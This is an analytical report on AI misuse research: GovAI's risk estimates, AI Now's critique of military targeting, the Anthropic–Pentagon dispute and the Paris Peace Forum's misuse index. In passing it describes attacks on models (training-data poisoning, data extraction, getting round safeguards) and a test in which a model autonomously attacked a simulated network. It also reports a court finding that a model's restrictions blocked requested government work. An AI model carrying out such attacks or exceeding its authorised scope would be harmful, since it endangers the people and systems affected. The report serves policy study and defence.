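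In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. None of the three included a sample question and answer, a full account of how testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or a specific result that would have disproved the report's conclusions.

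Such omissions can change how a reader sees the risk. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers ran the harder version they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests.

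McCaslin and colleagues also respond to the objection from companies that full disclosure would help attackers. A company can leave the sensitive details out of its report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Outsiders would still not see the details, but they would not have to rely on the company's word alone. Like PAI's guidelines, the standard is voluntary.

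### Cybercrime, worms and the power grid

GovAI's three studies from 2026 measure harm in money. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked how much AI would have to increase cybercrime to cause $100 billion in damage, a threshold that some companies use. They first needed to know what cybercrime costs now, but the 27 estimates they examined ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Firms that sell security products have an incentive to publish high estimates.

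They therefore made their own estimate by scaling up surveys of British businesses and American individuals to the whole world and adding spending on defence. This gave about $500 billion a year: $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in costs to businesses, and $100 billion for defence. They left out costs that are harder to measure, such as stolen designs and damaged reputations.

On this estimate, AI would add $100 billion if it increased cybercrime by 20%, which criminals could achieve by running existing schemes more efficiently. A 2% increase would add $10 billion, and a 0.2% increase would add $1 billion. But the 90% range for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion, so reaching $100 billion could take an increase of 10% to 100%. Lukosiute and colleagues also accept that the data are too poor to show such an increase directly, so a company's model could pass the threshold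 without anyone being able to prove it. The researchers suggest looking for other signs, such as AI-written code in malware and discussion of AI tools on criminal forums.

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, are closer to the single catastrophes that most companies' safety policies address. Halstead and Righetti studied worms that destroy or lock up data. The worst examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion in 2017. Both used powerful attack software that had leaked from the US National Security Agency weeks earlier. Halstead and Righetti infer that developing such software is the main obstacle, since attackers used it so quickly once they had it.

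They then asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to imagine that freely downloadable AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such software within three months. Under this scenario, the median estimated chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such attacks rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and they disagreed widely about which attackers would be willing and able to act.

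The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. In 2026, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at writing attack software. Halstead and Righetti had not tested Mythos in depth, but they found it hard to rule out that an equally capable downloadable model without safeguards would meet their threshold. They now call the forecasts conservative. A threat model can evidently go out of date between the survey and publication, though its account of the obstacles attackers face may stay accurate for longer than its forecast dates.

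The median respondent thought the risk would fall if the company kept the model on its own computers with safeguards, or gave trusted defenders a four-month head start before releasing it for download. But several doubted that defenders could do enough in four months, and others noted that skilled attackers could probably get round the safeguards.

GovAI's study of the power grid, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026), had a less alarming result. Matthew van der Merwe estimates that to cause $100 billion in damage, an attack would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for about a week, some 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, so AI could not make the attack easy by removing one obstacle. A leading state may already be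 capable of such an attack, but fear of retaliation would deter it outside a war.

Van der Merwe concludes that companies should not base costly safeguards on this scenario. AI that let amateurs carry out such an attack would probably create worse dangers elsewhere first. A $10 billion attack looks much easier and may be a more useful threshold. GovAI deserves credit for publishing this result, since an institute that studies dangers has some incentive to find them.

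### The problem of false precision

A common objection to this work is that precise figures make weak evidence look stronger than it is. The objection is older than AI, and Righetti reviews a long debate over whether to quantify terrorism risk at all. Experts with similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, warned that past events are of little use for checking forecasts of very rare ones.

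In Righetti's results, a chance of 0.15% a year means one epidemic in nearly 700 years on average, and a chance of 1% means one in a century. Even if AI raised the risk as much as Righetti fears, the next decade would most likely pass without such an attack, so a decade without one would be little evidence that Righetti was wrong. The damage from real events is also uncertain. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of WannaCry at about $1 billion, but four months earlier they and Lukosiute had cited a high estimate of $10 billion.

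Righetti replies that decision-makers have to act under uncertainty anyway, and that a simple model at least makes their assumptions visible. Readers can enter their own numbers in a web version and see the results. Halstead and Righetti add that they give wide ranges, intend their figures only as a guide to the order of magnitude, and consider explicit estimates better than "relying on intuition alone".

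This answer works well for people who read the full studies, but less well for those who see only a headline. The abstract of the bioterrorism report gives the rise from 0.15% to 1.0% without the ranges, and GovAI reprinted that abstract in its annual report. The range with AI is 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate for today. The size of the increase is probably less uncertain than either figure, because many of the same unknowns affect both.

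The precision needed also depends on how people use the estimates. GovAI's studies can help people choose which threats to deal with first, which the 2018 report on malicious use did not do. An official can learn from them that computer worms are a better reason for costly safeguards than a $100 billion attack on the grid, and this ranking could still be right if the estimates were quite far off. Errors that large would matter more in deciding whether a particular model has passed a $100 billion threshold, where companies could also choose whichever assumptions suited them.

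The choice of which dangers to estimate also matters, because officials may give more attention to those with numerical estimates. The AI Now Institute argues that the focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons draws attention away from military uses of AI. GovAI said in its annual report that it hoped to study states' use of AI, including for military purposes, in 2026.

### Fellowships, seminars and advice

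GovAI also spreads knowledge through its fellowships, which give researchers three months to work on a project and meet specialists. Former fellows have gone to the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among other places. The annual report gives two figures for the number of fellows in 2025, 74 in Garfinkel's introduction and 81 in the section on training. About 18,000 people applied.

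About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. GovAI accepts fewer than one applicant in 200, though, and many of those it picks would probably have found such jobs anyway. The programme may still affect what they know when they start work.

GovAI also takes on researchers for a year and lends some of them to other bodies, including the British government's technology department and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Kamile Lukosiute, who co-wrote the cybercrime study, had worked on AI security at Cisco and on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as intended, at Anthropic, according to GovAI's staff profile, *Kamile Lukosiute*. Few people have worked in both AI and security, and hiring them can save an institute years of helping the two fields understand each other.

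Some of these discussions happen in private. In February 2025, GovAI held a closed reception in Paris, under the Chatham House Rule, on how outsiders could help improve companies' safety policies. In July, it hosted a London seminar on AI and weapons of mass destruction, where Righetti presented forecasts and McCaslin and Reed spoke about testing standards. GovAI's researchers also comment on companies' safety policies and say that requests for such advice are growing. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this advice companies follow.

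GovAI has had a more visible part in European regulation. Its researcher Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their legal duties. The code lists large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks among the risks that companies must assess. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that this could cover many small attacks as well as a single disaster. If so, their estimate of everyday cybercrime would be relevant to what the law requires.

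These roles give GovAI's researchers unusual access to both regulators and the companies they regulate. This helps them build realistic threat models, but could also make them reluctant to offend either side. STREAM is one small sign that they will criticise companies in public. Reed and colleagues sent draft assessments to the three companies' safety teams, considered the objections, and then published the scores.

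## The AI Now Institute and military use of commercial AI

AI Now is mainly a critic. It publishes research on what it thinks governments and companies are doing wrong, and takes its arguments to legislators and journalists. GovAI, by contrast, lends staff to governments and shows companies its draft assessments. Since 2024, much of AI Now's criticism has been about armed forces using commercial AI models, often with the makers' permission. Studies of misuse tend to leave this practice out.

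### From Project Maven to the press

Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google founded AI Now at New York University in 2017, a year after they ran a symposium with the White House on the social effects of AI. The institute has since left the university. It first became known for its work on bias, labour and surveillance, and Whittaker testified to Congress about facial recognition in 2020.

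In 2018, Whittaker was one of the Google employees who protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video. Google let its contract lapse, but Maven continued and grew into a targeting system that the data company Palantir supplies.

Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, said in Democracy Now!'s broadcast interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that she had worked on safety in nuclear defence and aviation before she joined OpenAI. She tends to ask, as an engineer would, whether a system is reliable enough for its job, and is impatient with speculation about the goals a future model might have.

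Her comments in the press probably reach more people than her papers do. When the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that Israel was using American AI models in war, she called it the "first confirmation" that anyone was directly using commercial models in warfare, and the AI Now Institute reposted the remark on its website. After reports in 2026 that US forces were using AI to help plan air attacks on Iran, the institute posted her description of speed as "a cover for indiscriminate targeting". These remarks give her conclusions without her reasoning, most of which is in two papers.

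### Personal data and targeting

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that the policy debate had fixated on whether AI might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and that the rules reflected this worry. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no existing model reached these thresholds, so the order in effect exempted the models that armed forces were starting to use. The paper also argues that keeping a model's parameters secret is futile, since an attacker can learn a good deal about a model just by querying it.

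Their next premise is that commercial models already serve intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). Microsoft had suggested to the Pentagon that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help its computers "see" a battlefield. Primer, a defence contractor, advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources, and Scale AI offered US special forces an "AI ammo-factory". In 2024 these examples were better evidence of what companies wanted to sell than of what soldiers were using, though the Associated Press report soon provided some evidence of use. Khlaaf and colleagues also point to Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Israel used to choose targets in Gaza, but acknowledge that none is a foundation model.

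Developers train commercial models on information about huge numbers of people, some scraped from the web and some bought from data brokers. An attacker can test whether a record was in the training data, make the model reproduce parts of that data, or use its answers to train a copy. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" a person's data, but researchers found that the update can let an attacker reconstruct it. Khlaaf and colleagues infer from these weaknesses that a hostile state could use commercial models to find and track people, and that no existing safeguard reliably prevents this.

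The last premise concerns risks to the army that buys the model. An adversary can plant false or malicious material on web pages that developers are likely to use for training, or bribe one of the many workers who rate a model's answers. Military engineers normally insist on traceability, a record of where every part of a system came from, but nobody can provide that record for a model trained on much of the web. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that military AI and personal data may need to be kept separate from commercial foundation models. They want governments to treat personal data in training sets as a security risk and to limit exports of models trained on bulk personal data, as they already limit exports of the data itself. They also ask whether armies could build their own models from scratch, but warn that such models would still make mistakes and leak data.

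The argument that commercial models put the military itself at risk is the most convincing, partly because some people in the armed forces agree with it. The US Navy's chief information officer said that these models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

The argument about personal data is weaker. An attacker can usually recover only scattered fragments that a model has memorised, not a file on a chosen person. The research that Khlaaf and colleagues cite on copying a model's parameters also does not show that secrecy is futile. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of those studies, recovered only a small part. A state that wants to know where someone is can buy location data or intercept phones. Gaza therefore shows how dangerous personal data can be in a targeting system, but not that the data has to come from a chatbot. Removing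 personal data from training sets would also do little to stop an army from giving a model data that it had collected itself.

### How safe is safe enough

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) ask how much risk is acceptable and who should decide. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later worked on nuclear power and helped create quantitative risk analysis. Starr distinguished risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should calculate the risk and let others choose the threshold.

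For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk of everyday life, and a design target of 10⁻⁸, or one death a year per 100 million people. (The footnote quoting him also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million, ten times as high.) Engineers grade safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, in a similar way. At the lowest of the four standard levels, the function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01%.

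AI companies' safety policies are less exact. Khlaaf and Myers West quote promises that models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", which give no figure for its likelihood or scale. They also accuse companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means borrowing engineers' terms and changing their meaning. For example, a safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Google DeepMind used the term when describing how it would set a target for its safeguards, but an engineer would need the target before starting. Red-teaming in cybersecurity means staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation notices and responds, while in AI it often means prompting a model until it produces something harmful.

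They worry that an officer who sees familiar terms will assume that a model has met the standard those terms usually describe. They also doubt that general tests are of much use to an army. Aviation regulators certify specific aircraft designs against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on a set of puzzles is a poor guide to whether it can identify a rocket launcher in fog.

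This account explains well how the lack of a common language can do harm, but it is less fair to people who study misuse. Engineers know what a reactor is for and can count how often a valve sticks, whereas criminals choose what to use a model for, so testing what the model can do is a reasonable place to start. GovAI's biological estimates partly address the complaint about vagueness, since they are in expected deaths, but they don't address the complaint about authority, because the companies chose the thresholds against which GovAI measures the harm.

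### Anatomy of an AI kill chain

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a non-profit that has documented conflicts since 2014, released an illustrated online story about an AI-assisted attack. AI Now says AI experts, conflict specialists and storytellers created the story. AI Now also published work on defensive AI agents that month.

A kill chain is the steps an army takes to find a target, attack it and check the result. Airwars and the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* divides it into six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and assessment. It tells a fictional story, with short notes explaining the technology at each stage.

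An army is watching an enemy town. Its software scans satellite images and flags twelve unusual sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army tracks every phone that enters the building. One phone sends a text, and a language model's translation includes the words "launching soon". The analyst doesn't speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. Records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Another program has used his contacts, posts and movements to score his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, the cut-off. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score. A drone then films people loading boxes into trucks, software uses their size and gait to classify them as men of military age, and the analyst recommends a strike.

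Errors can also occur when an army estimates the effects of an attack. Khlaaf and Myers West cite an Israeli program that counted nearby mobile phones to predict how many civilians a strike might affect. It did not account for phones that were switched off or for children who had none.

Airwars and the AI Now Institute say that advanced militaries use these technologies today, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. The evidence is strongest for single components. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that a model used by Israeli forces had confused an Arabic word meaning "payment" with one meaning "payload". The error put people on a target list until someone caught it. *Comprendre les défaillances de la chaîne d'élimination automatisée* (Guillaud, 2026) cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in unfamiliar terrain or uncertain conditions.

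AI Now's main technical point is that mistakes build up along the chain. If each of six steps were right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, all six would be right about 53% of the time. A real chain could do better if a later step exposes an earlier mistake, or worse if an analyst who has seen a high score reads everything else as confirmation.

A made-up case can show how a wrongful strike might happen, but not how often it does. In this one, every component errs in the same direction and nobody has time to ask a colleague. Khlaaf went further in the interview, putting the systems' baseline accuracy at 30% to 60% and suggesting that this was not really different from indiscriminate targeting. That seems too strong. A program that fails to recognise most trucks in the snow is a bad one, but its errors don't lead directly to strikes, and its accuracy on one task in poor conditions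 cannot describe the whole targeting process.

Records of real strikes would be better evidence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of early military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased after the United States introduced AI into its targeting, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, since the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed, but it does count against the claim that AI makes war more precise. Better data may be hard to get. A US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If so, neither the Pentagon nor its critics can show how AI affects civilian harm.

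### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and its military customer fell out over who decides how an army may use a commercial model. Anthropic did not object to military work in general. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from a court opinion, reports that the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

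In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth declared under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing that the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

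Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in court in California and Washington. On 27 August Rita Lin, a judge in California, ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but it could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid contractors to do unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

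A month later the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the parallel case. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the majority's reasons. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation already under way. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic favours more regulation of AI.

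By mid-October Anthropic had asked the court's full bench to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). Frazier (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind when it passed the law. On 20 November the request was still pending. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

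Anthropic might not regain the work even if it wins. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI tasks off Anthropic's models by October, and that officials described early use of other leading models tuned for the military.

AI Now objects to uses that Anthropic had left open. Khlaaf said in her interview that the Pentagon had confirmed it was using Claude, through Maven, to help make targeting decisions. She also said that an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, had caused 160 civilian casualties, and that it was still unclear whether AI had played any part. More than 200 organisations, led by Access Now and Amnesty International, demanded that governments and companies stop using AI in kill chains altogether. Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military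 Kill Chains* repeats reports cited by Access Now that Maven, with Claude built in, helped to identify and rank over 1,000 targets in roughly 24 hours. Using Claude to help select targets would not have broken Anthropic's two rules if people approved the strikes.

The Pentagon and AI Now do agree that a commercial model can be a vulnerability in a military supply chain. AI Now worries about corrupted training data, while the Pentagon worried that a supplier might refuse its requests. Replacing Claude with another company's model addresses only the Pentagon's concern.

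### Whether authorised use is misuse

Under SIPRI and the UN's definition, misuse depends on what the maker wants. Using Claude for targeting was therefore not misuse while Anthropic allowed it, but building a fully autonomous weapon on Claude would have been, even if the weapon was lawful. A contract for "any lawful use" would leave little that counts as misuse, because the maker agrees in advance to whatever the law permits. The same use could stop being misuse once the contract was signed, even though nothing would change for the people under attack.

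Brundage and colleagues' looser definition would cover a wrongful strike whatever the contract's terms. But any attack, even a lawful one on soldiers, makes somebody less secure, so their definition could cover nearly all of warfare.

AI Now does not really need the word "misuse". Most of what goes wrong in Christo's story is accidental, such as a bad translation, and the three-minute deadline is the kind of structural pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described in 2019. Calling authorised targeting misuse may weaken AI Now's case, because the Pentagon can reply that it had permission. It is more useful to ask whether a strike complied with the laws of war and whether anyone had shown that the system was fit for the task, since the maker's consent does not answer either question.

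### Competition for attention

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the focus on "hypothetical" CBRN weapons has hidden the military uses of AI that already kill people. The 2023 executive order supports this argument to some extent, as do company safety policies, which cover possible misuse by terrorists in much more detail than possible use by defence ministries. However, diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons years before anyone worried that chatbots might help make a pathogen, and in 2026 the military use of Claude became the subject of a national dispute while companies went on testing their models for biological risks.

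A government testing team has limited staff, and a legislature may pass only one AI bill in several years, so an institute has good reason to argue about which risks should come first. But calling a risk hypothetical is a weak argument for giving it less attention. Although nobody has yet used AI to cause an epidemic, a rare event can still deserve attention if it could kill a million people. Khlaaf and colleagues also suggest tracking the sources of training data as a way to limit every class of AI weapon. Developers who did this could look for dangerous biological data and personal records at the same time, so the two causes may compete for attention less than AI Now implies.

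### The case for military adoption

Supporters of military AI usually answer that people remain in charge. In a clip played on Democracy Now!, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI cuts work that took hours or days to seconds. Khlaaf replied that people under pressure tend to accept what a computer recommends, which psychologists call automation bias. She therefore sees little practical difference between an autonomous weapon and a system that only advises.

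*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) makes a similar point, using an incident involving false intelligence from AI during the war with Iran. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September also warned that targeting may outpace people's ability to check it. Cooper's two claims are in tension, because an officer who approves targets in seconds has little time to find a mistake. The human check is therefore most useful where the army gives up some of the speed.

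Another defence is that human analysts also make mistakes, so AI only has to do better. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. AI does fail differently, but that is a weak reason to refuse the comparison. Where no translator is available, the alternative to a machine translation may be a guess, or no warning of an attack. A fairer test would give teams with and without AI the same past cases and count the wrongful identifications, much as Hong and colleagues compared novices in a laboratory. Armed forces could run such a trial without risk to anyone.

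Supporters also cite competition with China. Many security professionals surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology feared that rivals' AI would erode America's lead. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that unreliable systems would weaken the United States, so lowering standards to win a race is self-defeating. Their argument holds for systems that don't work, but it is less persuasive for those that work fairly well, because an army that waits decades for an agreed threshold could suffer for the delay.

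The hardest objection for AI Now concerns who should decide in a democracy. The appeals court wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves argue that technologists should not decide how much risk society accepts, and Anthropic, a technology company, chose its two prohibitions itself. But the two researchers want legislatures, courts and civil society to set the limits after public debate, and a minister's three-day ultimatum is not much closer to that process than a company's terms of service. Congress could settle the matter by writing limits into law, which would bind every supplier and keep the Pentagon from depending on any one company's principles.

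In May 2025, the machine learning researchers Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that AI researchers should take part at every stage of regulating weapons that use AI to choose targets or make battlefield decisions. They warned that these weapons could cause unexpected escalation, perform unreliably in unfamiliar surroundings and weaken human oversight. They proposed defining the weapons by how they behave, because existing rules do not separate them from older automatic ones. They also feared that military demand would make AI research less open.

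This fits Starr's division of labour if researchers explain how a system fails and elected officials decide how much failure to accept, though it may sound like the rule by technologists that AI Now opposes. Researchers would also need access to test results and strike records, many of which companies and armies keep secret.

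## The Paris Peace Forum and the reporting of actual misuse

Records of how criminals use AI are hard to obtain because the companies that hold them decide what to publish. Each company's records are also incomplete, since no company sees an entire crime. The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, has brought governments, companies and civil society groups together every year since 2018. It is trying to combine what they know about cyberattacks.

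*Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace*, a July 2026 white paper from the Paris Peace Forum, argues that people know a good deal about what AI models could do in an attack, but much less about how attackers actually use them and to what effect. For three years, most work on the problem has tested what models can do, often before their release.

The UK's AI Security Institute had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network. In three of ten attempts, the model completed all 32 steps without human help, but the network had no staff trying to stop it. The result suggests that an AI system could take over a poorly defended network. It doesn't show how the system would fare against a competent security team, or that any criminal has used AI this way. In the attacks that defenders have observed, people mostly still direct the AI or give it only part of the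 work.

The Forum assumes that attackers use AI and asks how much it adds to their abilities, which specialists call uplift, and how much harm results. This is sensible because a count of attacks that involved AI would not distinguish a criminal who had a chatbot correct the spelling in a ransom note from one who could not have attacked without AI.

Companies and governments are already acting on the fear of misuse. Pablo Rice, who runs the Forum's programme, warned diplomats at a meeting in July that misuse had become a common justification for restricting access to the strongest models, although there was little evidence on how attackers use AI (United Nations, *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*, transcript, 2026).

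### Who sees what

Suppose a criminal uses a commercial AI model to prepare a break-in at a hospital. The model's developer can see what the criminal asked for, and perhaps that the model refused, but usually cannot see whether the criminal used the answers or whether the attack worked.

A firm that monitors the hospital's network may notice unusual traffic or data leaving the building. Another firm's software on the hospital's computers records which programs ran and which files they opened. These firms are much closer to the harm, but neither can see the criminal's requests to the model, so they usually cannot establish that AI was involved.

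Police may learn from the hospital what the attack cost. However, Interpol, which contributed to the white paper, points out that AI is often only one part of a larger criminal scheme, so it is hard to compare cases between countries or work out what AI added. Many victims, particularly of sexual extortion, also never go to the police.

If a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private computer, nobody else sees the requests. The Forum believes that attackers are moving to such models, which is plausible but hard to verify because this use is hidden. A fall in the misuse that Anthropic or OpenAI detects would therefore not necessarily mean that there is less misuse overall, since attackers may have switched to open-weight models.

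Resellers hide some of the rest by opening large numbers of commercial accounts under false identities and selling access to them. The developer still receives the requests but doesn't know who sent them, and might mistake many customers of one reseller for a single attacker.

Pooling these records would not be enough to solve the problem, because the firms keep them in different formats and under different laws, and they have no agreed standard for calling an incident AI-related. The hospital's staff also have no urgent reason to find out whether a person or a machine wrote the code, because they have to stop the intrusion either way. The Forum therefore expects to learn more about general trends than about AI's part in any one attack. Officials deciding whether to restrict a model have the greatest need to know what AI contributed, but they are far removed from the hospital's response.

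### Figures from firms that sell security

The figures on real attacks in the Forum's white paper come from companies that sell security products or services. Palo Alto Networks found that in the fastest intrusions, attackers took a median of 72 minutes from first entry to stealing data, about four times as fast as a year earlier. CrowdStrike reported that operations by attackers who use AI rose by 89% in 2025. KELA estimated that mentions of malicious AI tools on criminal forums and similar sites roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024. IBM put the average cost of a data breach at about $4.4 million.

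These companies have expertise and data that few others can match, but they benefit when customers are worried. GovAI's researchers faced the same problem with estimates of the cost of cybercrime. The white paper also cites public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in tests that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every four months. These tests do not measure what attackers do.

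None of the companies' figures measures uplift. Attackers may have become faster for several reasons, and mentions of a criminal tool don't show that anyone bought it. The Forum acknowledges that most cost estimates do not separate the effect of AI. The 89% rise is the hardest figure to interpret because, according to the white paper, security firms usually can't tell whether an attacker used AI. CrowdStrike must have had some way of deciding which attacks to count. If its analysts became better at spotting AI, or more inclined to look for it, the count would have risen even if attackers had changed nothing.

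Public bodies support the general picture. In November 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency concluded that AI was industrialising cyberattacks and leaving defenders less time before attackers exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). Interpol believes AI is accelerating existing crime. It sees the clearest effects in crimes that were already easy to scale up, such as online scams, phishing and ransomware, where AI makes messages more convincing and helps criminals who lack technical or language skills.

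In *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Hakmeh (2026) agrees that AI has made it easier to become an attacker, but points out that most attacks still exploit old and familiar weaknesses. An official from Singapore's cybersecurity agency similarly said at the UN meeting that AI finds weaknesses faster but does not always create new ones. So a hospital with little money should probably fix the flaws it already knows about before it buys protection against AI. This evidence is less useful to a legislator, since a law restricting powerful models would do little about attackers who manage well enough with weaker ones.

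### The proposed network and its index

The Paris Peace Forum (2026) launched the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC) on 8 July. The white paper lists three pillars, which are mapping misuse in an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index, briefing diplomats and officials on the results, and helping individual governments build the expertise to respond. The third is aimed especially at middle-sized powers. Rice told the UN meeting that most states may have felt left out of a debate that centres on the United States, Europe and the most advanced powers.

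The Forum has not been entirely consistent about these plans. The white paper's summary describes the third pillar as bringing in countries and industries that have had little part in such work so far, but the launch announcement has only two workstreams. The second is meant to strengthen independent research on what AI can do in cyberattacks. CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats* reported that a quick-response coalition was one of the main goals. Yet the white paper says INTAiC will not exchange warnings in real time, and an annual index would be of little use during an attack.

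The Forum proposes to combine five kinds of evidence in the index. Developers would supply trends in attempts to misuse their models, and security firms would describe how attacks unfold. Forecasts of which software flaws attackers will exploit would show how quickly defenders have to act. Prices on criminal markets would indicate how easily low-skilled criminals can buy advanced tools, and anonymous records from hospitals, charities and local governments would show who gets hurt. Prices may be the most useful addition, because criminals who pay for a tool presumably think it helps them, while people who post about one online may only be talking.

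Partners keep control of their own data and contribute what they choose, or what they have already published. This makes it easier to join, but the index still depends on the same selective disclosures. At the launch, the Forum named ten organisations whose experts were contributing, including Orange Cyberdefense, the Cyber Threat Alliance and Protect.ngo, which represented civil society in the white paper. Microsoft was the only large AI developer among them. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the evidence gap on AI misuse and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Google's chief threat analyst provided a quotation for the white paper and that Google's threat team attended a breakfast the Forum held at a security conference. But Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not on the July list, and these companies hold much of the evidence on what attackers ask models to do.

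The Forum planned to release the first index at its meeting in Paris on 10 and 11 November 2026. The meeting opened on schedule, but Xinhua's *Paris Peace Forum urges global cooperation amid rising pressures on multilateralism* (2026) does not mention the index, and it is unclear whether the Forum published it then. The index will be more useful than the white paper's figures if it explains how each contributor decides that an incident involved AI. Otherwise, it would mostly republish existing company statistics under a more neutral name.

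### The channels that already exist

INTAiC joins several existing ways to pass on knowledge of misuse or of the weaknesses that allow it.

| Channel | What it mainly carries | Who gets the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Company threat reports | Selected cases that the company stopped | The company, and sometimes police and other firms |
| Frontier Model Forum | Methods for testing models and limiting risk | Member companies |
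| Government AI institutes | Results of tests on models | The government and usually the developer |
| Flaw disclosure | Weaknesses in a model, its safeguards or other software | The maker, and later sometimes the public |
| INTAiC | Trends from several kinds of source | Each contributor keeps its own |

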